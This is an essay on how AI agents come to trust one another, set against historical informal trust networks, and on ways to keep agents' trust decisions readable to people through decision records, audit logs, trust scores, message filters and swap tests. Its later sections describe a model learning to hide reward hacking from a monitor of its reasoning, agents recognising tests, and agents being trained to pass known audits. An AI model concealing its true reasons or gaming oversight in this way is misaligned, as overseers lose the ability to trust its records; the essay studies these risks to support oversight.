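The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards that many companies and government agencies follow. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking basic questions, such as which information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity. In August, Fisher was still arguing in a post on NIST's blog, *Back to the Future* (2026), that AI agents need a strong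 identity foundation. The concept paper certifies nothing, so it has no users to count. It also concentrates on agents inside an organisation, where one employer can issue every identity, unlike the situation of an AI travel agent dealing with strangers.

The US government has a similar gap. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He wants each agent to have something like a digital birth certificate, which would be the basis for deciding what the agent may do. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. Until such a system is running, an agent from one agency has no common credential to show to an agent from another.

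## Historical evidence: informal trust beside formal institutions

People have long run informal systems of trust beside official ones. Helmke and Levitsky (2004), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, define informal institutions as shared rules that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. In an example from the 2003 working paper behind the article, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they take off their hats in church because others expect it, so only the second involves an informal institution. By the same test, a signal shared among AI agents is not a shadow institution unless the agents also enforce shared rules.

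In their working paper, Helmke and Levitsky distinguish four types of informal institutions by whether the official rules work and whether people's goals are compatible with what those rules are meant to achieve. The last column of the table below applies each type to the travel agents.

| Type | Official rules | People's goals | Human example | Possible version among travel agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
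| Complementary | Work | Compatible | Customs of courtesy and specialisation in the US Senate | Using a familiar supplier to break a tie between valid credentials |
| Accommodating | Work | In conflict | Dutch officials' open tolerance of soft drugs | Collecting the three quotes a policy requires, then always picking the usual partner |
| Substitutive | Fail | Compatible | Mexican parties settling election disputes privately when few people trusted the electoral courts | Vouching for one another because the registry's ratings are worthless |
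| Competing | Fail | In conflict | Ghanaian civil servants who owed jobs to their relatives | Passing users' data to favoured partners despite a confidentiality rule |

Helmke and Levitsky expect a substitutive informal institution to weaken once the official one becomes effective, and a complementary one to change mainly when the wording of the official rules changes. They also warn that a failing official institution doesn't guarantee an informal replacement, because there may be no stable rules of any kind. The same could be true among AI agents, whose registries are nearly empty.

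### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a Jewish merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could ship goods to Palermo and have another merchant sell them there. That agent could report a lower price than the buyer paid and keep the difference. Many merchants who faced this problem had roots in North Africa west of Egypt, and historians call them the Maghribi traders. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat kept a storeroom, the Cairo Geniza, for discarded papers that might contain the name of God.

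Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends an explanation first published in 1989. The traders hired mostly one another as agents, wrote to each other about agents' conduct, and avoided anyone they believed had cheated another trader. They relied on membership of the group and a good name within it as signals of trustworthiness.

Greif used a model to explain why a merchant who had lost nothing would join in the punishment. Suppose a booking agent earns 20 euros on each honest booking and could gain 600 by cheating once. It has ten travel agents as customers, and each will bring it ten bookings a year for two years, so each is worth 400 euros. Cheating pays if only the cheated customer leaves, because the booking agent gains 600 and loses 400, but not if all ten leave, because it then loses 4,000.

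Now suppose nine travel agents have already left. The booking agent has only 400 euros at stake with the tenth, so it has a reason to cheat the tenth too. The tenth should then leave, even if it has no grudge and doesn't think the booking agent is unusually dishonest. This reasoning depends on what each travel agent expects the others to do, much as a convention does.

The letters contain a few cases that fit the model. After people accused the trader Abun ben Sadaqa of embezzling a Maghribi's money, Abun complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. He cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. Another accused agent, Yahya ben Musa, wrote that people who owed him money had conspired to keep it.

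The accusations could also grow as they spread. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, quotes a trader who complained that one person said he owed a hundred, another said five hundred, and the supposed debt eventually became a thousand gold coins.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They point out that the traders drew up formal partnerships and used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They argue that none of Greif's examples proves that a coalition existed.

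Edwards and Ogilvie cite a translation in which Abun's accusers spoke in a "court", but Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. He adds that the scholarship they cite contains only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. But a small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that courts were unimportant, since a court that people take seriously can deter cheating without hearing many cases. The threat of exclusion can also deter cheating without being carried out often, so neither side can settle the dispute by counting cases.

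The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also finds that the business community's collective power helped enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. According to Bernstein, historians have found no evidence that the community ever excluded a fully established merchant.

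Bernstein argues that reputation could have worked without a formal coalition. Traders in each city knew one another well, and a few large merchants linked the cities by letter, so news could reach most people in a few steps. In places outside the postal routes, more than half of the transactions described in the letters led to a complaint about an agent or a report of a loss. This suggests that letters helped keep agents honest. But merchants also knew less about prices in those places, so some of the complaints may have come from bad luck rather than dishonesty.

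The evidence shows that a trader with a bad name could lose business with people he had not wronged, a stronger penalty than anyone has documented among agents on Moltbook. It doesn't show that the whole group acted together or that reputation replaced the courts. The practice was substitutive if courts could do little about a distant agent, as Greif believes, and complementary if they worked fairly well, as Edwards and Ogilvie believe. An observer therefore can't classify an informal institution without knowing how well the official one worked.

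Outsiders were at a disadvantage. Greif counts between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents in the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. The traders also seldom used Italian Jews as agents, although they considered trade with Christian countries very profitable. Greif's model explains this without assuming that the traders were hostile to outsiders, because an outsider who didn't expect work from the group had less to lose by cheating one of its members.

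Anyone in the market could watch these merchants buy and sell, often in front of witnesses. A merchant's reason for dropping an agent was usually in the letters, which few officials could have read because most were in Arabic written with Hebrew characters.

### Soviet blat

*Blat* was the Soviet practice of using friends and acquaintances to get scarce goods or to avoid official procedures. Ledeneva (2003), in *Informal Practices in Changing Societies*, describes it as an exchange of "favours of access" at public expense. For example, a shop assistant might put aside a pair of winter boots for a doctor, who would pay the normal price. A year later, the doctor might find a hospital bed for the shop assistant's cousin. Neither would pay the other for the favour, and no record would link the two favours.

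The signal was membership of a circle of *svoi* (roughly "one's own people") or an introduction from a member. Ledeneva's lecture *Economies of favors or corrupt societies?* (Baltic Worlds, 2014) describes a subtler signal, the "knowing smile", with which people showed that they understood the unwritten rules without stating them.

Nobody could sue over an unreturned favour, so members of the circle enforced its rules themselves. According to Ledeneva, people who insisted on the letter of the law when a friend needed help risked ostracism.

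People without connections, or blat, were shut out. In a letter from 1940, a citizen of Novgorod wrote that having no blat was equal to having no civil rights, because shops and officials answered "no". Favours also made shortages worse for strangers, since goods kept under the counter, such as boots, were not put on the shelf.

Every Soviet citizen knew about blat, but Joseph Berliner, one of the first Western scholars to study it, remarked that nobody relying on written sources would have guessed it existed. Favours were hard to trace because people often repaid them much later or through a third person. When Ledeneva asked Russians about blat in the 1990s, most smiled and replied, "Why ask me?" They spoke more freely about other people or about the past.

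The evidence is mostly testimony from emigrants in the 1950s and from Russians who spoke after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is good evidence of how blat worked, but not of how often people used it.

Blat combines two of the types. It was substitutive when people used it to get things the state had promised them, and competing when it diverted public goods to the well connected. Helmke and Levitsky allow for such mixtures.

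When market reforms ended the shortages, blat in the old sense almost disappeared, as one would expect of a substitute. But the habit of working through personal networks survived. Ledeneva finds that it moved into business and government, where it benefited officials and business people and harmed most others. Repairing an agent registry might likewise remove the original reason for a vouching network without ending the network, and its members could then use it for something worse.

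### Currency dealers' chat rooms

Dealers at rival banks used online chat rooms to discuss their clients' currency orders, and the banks kept the transcripts. On 12 November 2014, regulators in Britain, the United States and Switzerland fined six banks about $4.3 billion, largely because of what the transcripts contained.

Many of the conversations were about the 4 p.m. "fix", a benchmark exchange rate based on trades in the minute around 4 p.m. in London. Suppose clients ask a bank to buy them 100 million pounds at whatever rate the fix turns out to be. If the bank buys the pounds at an average of $1.6000 and the fix is $1.6005, it makes $50,000 at the clients' expense. A dealer who knows rivals' orders can better predict which way the rate will move. Several dealers who buy heavily in that minute can also help push it up.

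The dealers chose partners based on whom they knew personally and how useful their orders were. In 2019, the European Commission fined five banks more than €1 billion over similar chat rooms, which it described as "closed circles of trust". One chat room was called "Essex Express 'n the Jimmy" because nearly all its members lived in Essex and had met on the train to London.

Admission could involve a test. According to New York's financial regulator, members of a chat room called "the Cartel" gave one Barclays dealer a one-month trial and warned him, "mess this up and sleep with one eye open at night." In another published exchange, dealers asked whether a candidate would protect them "against our own branches". Exclusion was a serious threat because a dealer who lost access would also lose valuable information, but the warning isn't evidence of how often members excluded anyone.

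The rooms shut out clients, rival dealers and even members' colleagues at their own banks. They fit the competing type because rules on confidentiality and competition existed, but the banks did not enforce them effectively.

Clients could see the benchmark rate but not the conversations. The banks had complete transcripts all along, but keeping them achieved very little until someone had a reason to read them. The British regulator found failings that lasted from 2008 to 2013, and public scrutiny began only after Bloomberg News reported on the practice in June 2013.

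Even after investigators read the messages, they disagreed about what the messages proved. Four banks pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros. Britain's Serious Fraud Office closed its criminal investigation in 2016 for lack of evidence, and in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three former members of the Cartel. The cases had different defendants and standards of proof, so these outcomes don't contradict each other, but they show that even frank messages need interpretation.

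### The OpenPGP web of trust

OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting and signing messages, based on PGP, a program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. To write to a stranger securely, a user needs the stranger's public key and some assurance that it doesn't belong to an impostor. In OpenPGP's web of trust, users provide this assurance by checking one another's identities and signing one another's keys.

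GnuPG, a widely used free version, traditionally accepts a key under any of three conditions:

- the user has signed it personally;
- someone whom the user fully trusts to check keys has signed it;
- three people whom the user partly trusts to check keys have signed it.

The chain of signatures back to the user can have at most five steps. Like the OpenLife agents' version, it is evidence of identity but not of honesty.

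Most of this system was formal by Helmke and Levitsky's definition, since its designers published the rules. But the standard deliberately left vague how carefully a signer must check a key owner's identity. Users filled that gap with customs that were complementary in Helmke and Levitsky's terms, such as "key-signing parties" where they compared passports and key fingerprints.

Careless signers faced almost no penalty. A user could stop relying on someone's signatures, but the software kept that decision private, so a bad reputation didn't spread as it did in the Maghribi letters. At a conference of Debian software developers in 2006, Martin Krafft showed an identity card from an organisation that no state recognises, and most people who looked at it didn't object.

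The web of trust never covered most users. In *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011), Ulrich, Holz and colleagues analysed about 2.7 million published keys. Only about 45,000, or less than 2%, belonged to the main group, in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. Many of the remaining keys were probably abandoned, so the share among active users was probably higher. Still, two strangers would usually have found no chain between them. People who couldn't travel to meet other users, or couldn't safely show a passport, had little chance of joining.

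PGP was also hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it, and only a third succeeded. Later messaging apps such as Signal handled keys automatically and didn't ask users to judge how carefully a stranger had checked other people's passports.

Outsiders could see far more here than in the other three cases because public key servers showed who had signed whose key, which often revealed who had met whom. The servers also let anyone add a signature to anyone's key. In 2014, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson showed how an attacker could exploit careless checking by creating lookalikes of tens of thousands of well-connected keys. The lookalikes had the same short identifiers as the originals and had signed one another in the same pattern. Only a user who compared the full fingerprints would notice the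 difference.

In June 2019, attackers added roughly 150,000 signatures each to the keys of two prominent OpenPGP developers, which made the keys so large that GnuPG could hardly process them. The next month, GnuPG changed its default to ignore other people's signatures on keys from key servers. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, didn't distribute such signatures. The attack therefore cut off the main way the web of trust spread, but low use and difficult software had limited it long before.

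A small version survives where members share a project and have a reason to meet. Debian still requires new developers to have their keys signed by existing ones. Its developers also know what a signature is for, since a false identity could let someone put malicious code into widely used software.

### Scott's warning about legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott warned that making people record informal practices, such as trust, so that outsiders can see them can destroy what made those practices work. He calls a society "legible" when officials have simplified it into a form they can read and measure.

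Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, so that they could count the trees and forecast the timber yield. The first crop grew well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil. Later crops did worse because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had removed much of the life that kept the soil fertile.

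Human organisations also depend on knowledge and relationships that no official plan includes. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain through experience and can't easily write down. Workers can bring a factory almost to a halt just by following every rule exactly, which is one sign of how important this knowledge is. In the Soviet economy, *tolkachi*, or "pushers", used personal contacts to get the supplies their factories needed. Ledeneva argues that the planned economy could not have worked without them, although their methods broke its rules.

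The same could happen to a useful cue among AI agents. Suppose travel agents learn that reliable booking agents for guesthouses tend to ask what time the guest will arrive. If an overseer notices this and adds the question to an official checklist, swindlers will start asking it too, and signalling theory predicts that the cue will stop being informative. A good booking agent could also fail the checklist because its guesthouse has a night porter and it doesn't need to ask.

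Scott attributes the worst disasters to administrative simplification combined with excessive confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He doesn't argue that legibility always causes harm, and the same kinds of records also make vaccination campaigns and welfare payments possible. The German foresters went beyond mapping the old woodland and replanted it to match the map. An overseer can record why a travel agent chose a supplier without making every travel agent choose the same way.

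Whether a practice deserves protection also depends on whom it serves. The currency dealers had plenty of local knowledge, but much of it was clients' confidential orders, and clients lost nothing when regulators exposed the practice.

Observation can still change a practice without a change in the rules. Ledeneva notes in the Baltic Worlds lecture that someone who has analysed blat becomes unfit to take part in it, because blat depends on not looking too closely. People can also move to a channel that nobody records. In 2022, US regulators fined large financial firms about $1.8 billion because employees had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms didn't archive. Those cases concerned record-keeping rather than collusion, but they show how easily employees can move conversations out of a monitored system.

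### Testing the analogy

The people in all four networks kept the same identity, remembered how others had behaved and could suffer from exclusion. AI agents have these traits only in part, so lessons that depend on them may not fully apply to AI agents.

A merchant in Palermo could not easily escape a bad reputation, because he had a family and goods in other traders' hands and could not become someone else, but an AI booking agent's operator can give it a new name. In the earlier example, a cheating booking agent lost 4,000 euros when all ten customers left. If its operator could register a new name for 50 euros and win back the same amount of business within a month, the loss would be only about 217 euros, and cheating to gain 600 euros would be profitable again.

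Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when anyone can return under a new name, a community has to treat newcomers worse than established members to keep people honest. If every new booking agent had to work for six months without profit, a new name would cost 1,050 euros and cheating would no longer pay, but honest newcomers would bear the same cost. Holding the operator responsible is a better solution, because the operator usually outlasts its agents.

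A travel agent that forgets each job can't shun a company that cheated it yesterday. With a shared memory, though, ten thousand travel agents could learn about a fraud within seconds, whereas the Maghribi traders waited weeks for a letter. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that group punishment needs information that is accurate as well as fast. Copies of one model might all believe the same false accusation, then treat one another's warnings as confirmation. The accused might also have less time to respond than Abun, who wrote letters in his own defence.

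Nobody has shown that language models fear exclusion, and the shame that hurt Abun has no obvious counterpart among them. Deterrence requires neither emotion, because it works on any agent whose choices respond to the prospect of losing business. An agent instructed to protect its operator's long-term income might respond to that prospect. An agent whose operator plans to delete it tomorrow might not, unless it also considers the operator's interests.

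Vouching is especially weakened when one operator can run many copies of an AI agent. When three Maghribi merchants recommended a commercial agent, each risked a separate reputation, whereas three copies with the same operator risk only one. As with the OpenLife agents' signatures, the OpenPGP rule of accepting a key signed by three partly trusted signers would therefore offer little protection unless the signers had different operators.

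The lessons about exclusion depend much less on whether the members are people or AI agents. In all four cases, the network was useful to its members but hard for strangers to enter, and Greif's account explains this without assuming prejudice. An AI travel agent that uses only booking agents with a known history would likewise exclude an honest new one, and the loss wouldn't appear in its log.

These cases may also make informal trust look easier to discover than it is, because the history leaves out networks that had no records and no former members willing to talk. A religious custom preserved the letters, banks archived the chats, and key servers published the signatures. Blat became easier to study once people could talk about it openly after the Soviet Union collapsed.

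The human networks also needed contact, such as a letter, an introduction, an invitation or a signed key. AI agents with a shared prior don't need such contact, so an investigator looking for the equivalent of a chat room might find no messages.

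## Ways to keep agents' trust decisions readable by people

A trust decision is readable when people can see how the agent made it, check that account and challenge it. Designers can require fuller records, tie an agent's permissions to an explicit trust score, or restrict its messages to a fixed format. Auditors can also change what an agent sees and check whether its decision changes. These tests matter most when agents share a prior, because a shared prior may leave no trace in their messages or records.

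### A record of the decision

The log of the Lisbon booking showed that the chosen company had passed every check, but so had the rejected company. A decision record would also cover the alternatives. In the sketch below, A is the company whose name resembles that of a famous booking site. The gateway is a separate program that handles all the travel agent's messages.

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
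|---|---|---|
| Task | Three nights in Lisbon for under 600 euros | Traveller's app |
| Candidates | A, B, C and D, listed in that order | Gateway |
| Consulted | Cards and ratings of A and B; a forum page that mentions A | Gateway |
| Official checks | A and B both passed | Checking software |
| Credited | "A is well known, and the forum recommends it" | Travel agent |
| Ignored | "Ratings of A and B, because there are too few" | Travel agent |
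| Never opened | Cards of C and D | Gateway |
| Choice | A, for 585 euros, at 14:02 | Payment service |
| Replay file | Model version, instructions and the exact text the model received | Gateway |

The gateway can show that the travel agent opened the forum page, but not that the page influenced the choice. It can also show that nothing on C's card influenced the choice, because the card never reached the model. The ratings did reach the model, and an investigator has only the travel agent's own statement that it ignored them.

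If the travel agent's account is accurate, a single record is enough to expose a private shortcut. Thousands of records in the same format could expose a shared signal, for example if most travel agents gave a familiar name as their reason for trust. To find a shadow institution, an investigator would need records from many companies. They would look for refusals such as "no member has vouched for B", then for agents that lost business after dealing with B anyway.

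### Linking records between companies

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

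The draft proposes four kinds of record:

- **Interaction records** contain what the user asked for and approved, as well as conversations between agents.
- **Action records** show what an agent did, such as a call to the airline's booking system.
- **Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show when permissions changed, and why.

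Every record of a request carries the same trace number and a reference to the event before it. If a traveller's request included the word "cheap" and an agent dropped it, an auditor could use these to find that agent. Each party records its own part, and a service records the request it received, even if the agent reports sending something different. The parties can also register signed records in a transparency log, a list that nobody can alter without detection.

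These records would show who did what more reliably than why they did it. The draft's sample action record lists the agent, the user, the service, the operation and the permissions in force, but has no field for other services the agent could have used. The proposed interaction records could include a model's written reasoning where the model exposes it, so they might have room for a decision record like the one above.

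Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. The draft contains sample records but no trial, and it is an individual proposal with no formal standing as a standard.

The IETF has moved slowly on the subject. In July it declined a request for a meeting on this work, according to its tracking page for the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The meeting went ahead in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave most of the time to use cases, scope and a possible charter for a working group. Companies are therefore unlikely to have a common standard for these records soon.

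Agents often keep their own logs. To make these harder for operators to alter, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that each entry include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would break the chain. An operator with the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain, so Sharif also wants an outside party to hold evidence of it. Neither measure would reveal an action that the agent never logged.

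### What the law requires

Logging laws mostly require records of events, not of the reasons behind them. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary hotel bookings, so the travel agent would probably be exempt. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. They may therefore not yet apply even to a high-risk agent.

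Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, keep people accountable and monitor agents after deployment, but it does not create a legal duty to keep logs.

Sharif argues that current logs don't even meet auditors' needs under the AI Act, because they don't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. If they did, an auditor could see that the travel agent, not its user, chose A. The auditor would still need the decision record to learn which alternatives the agent considered, and other evidence to learn whether its stated reason was the real one.

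### When the recorded reason is not the real one

A model can leave out the true reason for a choice, and pressure to give acceptable reasons can make this more common. The clearest evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The quoted passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

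Google analysed a small training run that penalised shortcuts when the model discussed them in its written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model hacked 100 times at the start, a 26% increase would mean 126 hacks at the end. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have wrongly concluded that hacking had declined.

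In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. But this was one small run that did not produce a released model or involve trust between agents.

The same thing could happen to decision records. If a company penalised its travel agent for every record that credited a familiar name, the agent might learn to write "good value" instead and go on choosing familiar names. Customers could create similar pressure even if nobody trained the agent on its records. If they stopped using agents whose records looked embarrassing, developers would have a reason to keep the versions that wrote the most respectable explanations.

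A company can reduce this risk by using the reasons only to investigate and by correcting the choices directly, for example with the kind of retraining that weakened small models' preference for Amazon.

Even without such pressure, a recorded reason may be wrong. Models' stated preferences between news sources often did not match their choices, and a model may be unable to describe its own preferences accurately. It is therefore best to treat the "credited" line in a decision record as a claim to test.

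### Scores that limit permissions

Designers can limit the damage from misplaced trust even though an agent's real reason for trusting another may stay hidden. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent a risky permission only while its trust score is high enough. They are responding to the finding that agents told to trust a partner shared more than the task required.

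The system keeps separate scores for five aspects, or layers, of an agent's conduct. These are the accuracy of what it says, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to other agents, and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score uses a version of the beta reputation formula that gives failures extra weight. If an agent passes a share r of its checks and each failure counts three times as much as a success, its score settles at

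r / (r + 3(1 − r))

An agent that passes 90% of its checks therefore scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13.

The system then reduces the other scores if the agent's statements are inaccurate, because a polite agent that gives false information is still dangerous. A layer with score T has an effective score of

T × (1 − c(1 − E))

where E is the accuracy score and c, from 0 to 1, sets how much the layer depends on accuracy. Suppose the booking agent starts inventing hotel rooms but remains pleasant to deal with. If c is 0.5 for every other layer, and those layers don't affect one another, its scores are as follows.

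| Layer | Checks passed | Score | Effective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 93% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Role | 90% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Accountability | 90% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Institutional rules | 90% | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Nipu and colleagues combine the effective scores with a power mean, which stays close to the lowest score. With equal weights, it raises each effective score to the power −6, averages the results and raises that average to the power −1/6. Here the combined score is 0.16, whereas a plain average of the original scores would be 0.64. If access to payment details requires 0.55, the threshold in their simulation, the booking agent loses access even though it is polite.

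In that simulation, an agent's accuracy suddenly collapsed while its behaviour stayed good. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the permission after an average of 3.1 interactions. The simulation contained no language models. It generated the check results from reliability figures that the researchers chose, so it tested the arithmetic and not whether anyone can measure these qualities in a real agent.

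The fast response may also have a drawback. With the simulation's settings, three interactions would lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the combined score must have been close to the threshold before anything went wrong. An honest agent with a few unlucky checks could have lost its permission too. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

Real checks would also be slower. The travel agent can verify a signature immediately, but it may not learn that a hotel doesn't exist until the traveller arrives. Until then, the accuracy score can't reflect the error.

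These scores show what an agent is permitted to do, but not why it chose a partner. An overseer could find a possible private shortcut by looking for choices that contradict the scores, such as a travel agent that keeps choosing the lower-rated of two companies. But if the accountability layer used ratings from other agents, and those agents favoured familiar names, the official score would include that informal trust without showing it. The overseer would then need a record of where each rating came from.

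### Scores for individual messages

A system can also rate each message before the recipient acts on it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called A-Trust, which looks for six faults: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing.

A-Trust judges whether a message is trustworthy by measuring a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input, rather than by asking the model. He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one of the six faults, and recorded how strongly each part of Llama 3.1's attention mechanism responded to them. They then trained a simple statistical model for each fault to recognise its pattern. The system blocks a message if any of the six models' scores passes a threshold.

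In teams of four to six agents, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. When there was no attack and the team solved the task correctly, it wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages. Asking GPT-4o to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. He et al. see this as a sign that models' internal attention reveals more than their answers do, but the comparison used two different models, so the difference between the models could also explain the gap.

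The false alarms would matter in a mostly honest market. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are malicious, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 8% of the honest ones. It would block 16 malicious messages and about 78 honest ones. Blocking also raised the teams' error rates on their tasks by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points when nobody was attacking them.

He and colleagues also tested a rule that removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries contain a fault. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those malicious agents attacked persistently. An agent that behaved well in 19 bookings and cheated in the twentieth would stay far below the limit.

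A-Trust could give people a readable reason for rejecting a message, such as "factual error", but it wouldn't show why an agent trusts the sender. A clear, relevant and accurate message that recommends the usual partner would pass its checks. The system might also add to the advantage of fluent machine-written descriptions, because it treats awkward writing as a fault.

### Fixed message formats

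Designers can also limit what agents say to each other. A travel agent that must state its request in fields for dates, price and location has less room for the hints and flattery that free text allows. People and software can compare thousands of such messages much more easily.

In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) tested how a fixed format, or schema, affects the naming game. Their agents ran on Phi-3 Mini and chose among twelve names over 300 rounds. Some replied in ordinary language, while others had to reply with a short tag containing only a name and got one reminder if they failed. The table shows average agreement in groups whose agents remembered past interactions.

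| Agents | Interactions remembered | Free text | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 28% | 61% |
| 24 | 5 | 29% | 56% |
| 12 | 10 | 33% | 64% |
| 24 | 10 | 30% | 59% |

The format roughly doubled agreement. The abstract gives a larger figure, up to 5.8 times, but that matches a comparison of agents that had both the format and a ten-interaction memory with agents that had neither. Part of the doubling may come from the software that read the replies, since it could extract a name from a tag more reliably than from free text.

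Zhang and Woisetschläger conclude that a schema can steer how conventions form. Their results support this for how quickly and how much agents agree, but they don't report which names the agents settled on, so there is no evidence that a designer could use a format to choose the convention. They ran each setting only three times with one small model, and the results for 12 agents with the shorter memory varied widely.

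A fixed format could help an overseer notice a shared signal, because software can count how often agents put "steward" in a particular field. But by helping agents agree faster, the format could also help the signal spread before anyone has decided whether it is a good one.

Agents could also keep using informal signals within the permitted fields. A familiar company name fits in a field for names, and travel agents could respond to the order of a list without sending a message about it. A designer could remove those cues by hiding names during the first comparison and shuffling the list. But a name sometimes carries useful information, and, as Scott warned, a simplified form can leave out the knowledge that made a practice work.

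Different companies would also have to agree on the format. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record strong support in July 2026 for a working group on how agents communicate. But participants did not support the proposed scope as written, and they disagreed about what the group should produce.

### Swap tests

Auditors could test a deployed agent the way the choice experiments do, by changing one cue and seeing whether its choice changes. The replay file in the decision record would give them the material for this test.

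Suppose an auditor replays the Lisbon choice 40 times, rotating the order of the candidates. In 20 runs the companies keep their real names, and in the other 20 A and B swap names. Everything else on their cards stays the same. A wins 18 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second 20. The familiar name therefore raised A's chance of winning from 15% to 90%, a difference of 75 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20 points.

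The auditor can test the agent's stated reason in the same way. If the travel agent wrote that it chose A for its price, the auditor can make A more expensive than B. If the agent still chooses A, it probably had another reason. This test doesn't depend on the agent being honest or knowing its own preferences, so it is the best available answer to the problem in Google's training run.

A swap test works well for finding private shortcuts. If auditors run the same test on isolated agents from many companies, it can also reveal a shared prior. The test alone can't reveal a shadow institution, because an agent may avoid B out of its own preference or because it expects a penalty from other agents. To tell which, the auditor would have to change what the agent expects other agents to do.

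The test can fail in several ways:

- It covers only the cues that the auditor thinks of. Testing every combination of ten cues, each present or absent, would take 1,024 versions of the choice.
- A preference may appear only after certain experiences, as it did when Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. The auditor would then have to vary the agent's memory as well.
- Changing the name on a signed card makes the signature invalid. The auditor needs a test system that can sign the altered card, or the agent may reject it for a legitimate reason.
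- The agent may recognise the test and choose more carefully than usual. Replaying real bookings should make this less likely than using invented ones.
- The operator may have replaced the model since the booking, in which case the auditor is testing a different agent.

Even a successful test shows only that the name usually determines this agent's choice in these circumstances. That would be strong evidence in a dispute over the missing hotel, but it couldn't prove what happened inside the model when it made the original decision at 14:02.

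Swap tests could also lose their value if developers knew which ones to expect. A developer could train an agent to ignore names in the standard test without changing its preference for familiar web addresses. Auditors can make this harder by changing the cues and keeping some tests secret.

### Testing a whole group before release

An agent that passes every test alone may still adopt a bad convention in a group. A company that plans to release thousands of travel agents should therefore also test them together. Naming-game experiments provide a basic method, which the company could adapt to trust as follows:

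1. Ask each agent to choose a booking agent alone, with no memory of others.
2. Let groups of agents exchange recommendations over many bookings, and repeat this with fresh groups.
3. Exchange the names of good and bad booking agents in half of the groups, to see whether agreement follows the name or the quality of service.
4. Add some agents that always recommend one company, and increase their number until the group changes its choice.
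5. Have one agent use a company that the others avoid, and see whether they stop dealing with that agent.

The first two steps help separate a shared prior from adaptation. The third shows whether the shared signal is worth following, which can't be learned from arbitrary names. The last is a check for the penalties that distinguish a shadow institution.

A company that tests a design only a few times could easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that the design is safe. In one of Zhang and Woisetschläger's settings, average agreement was 61%, but with three runs the standard error was about 17 percentage points.

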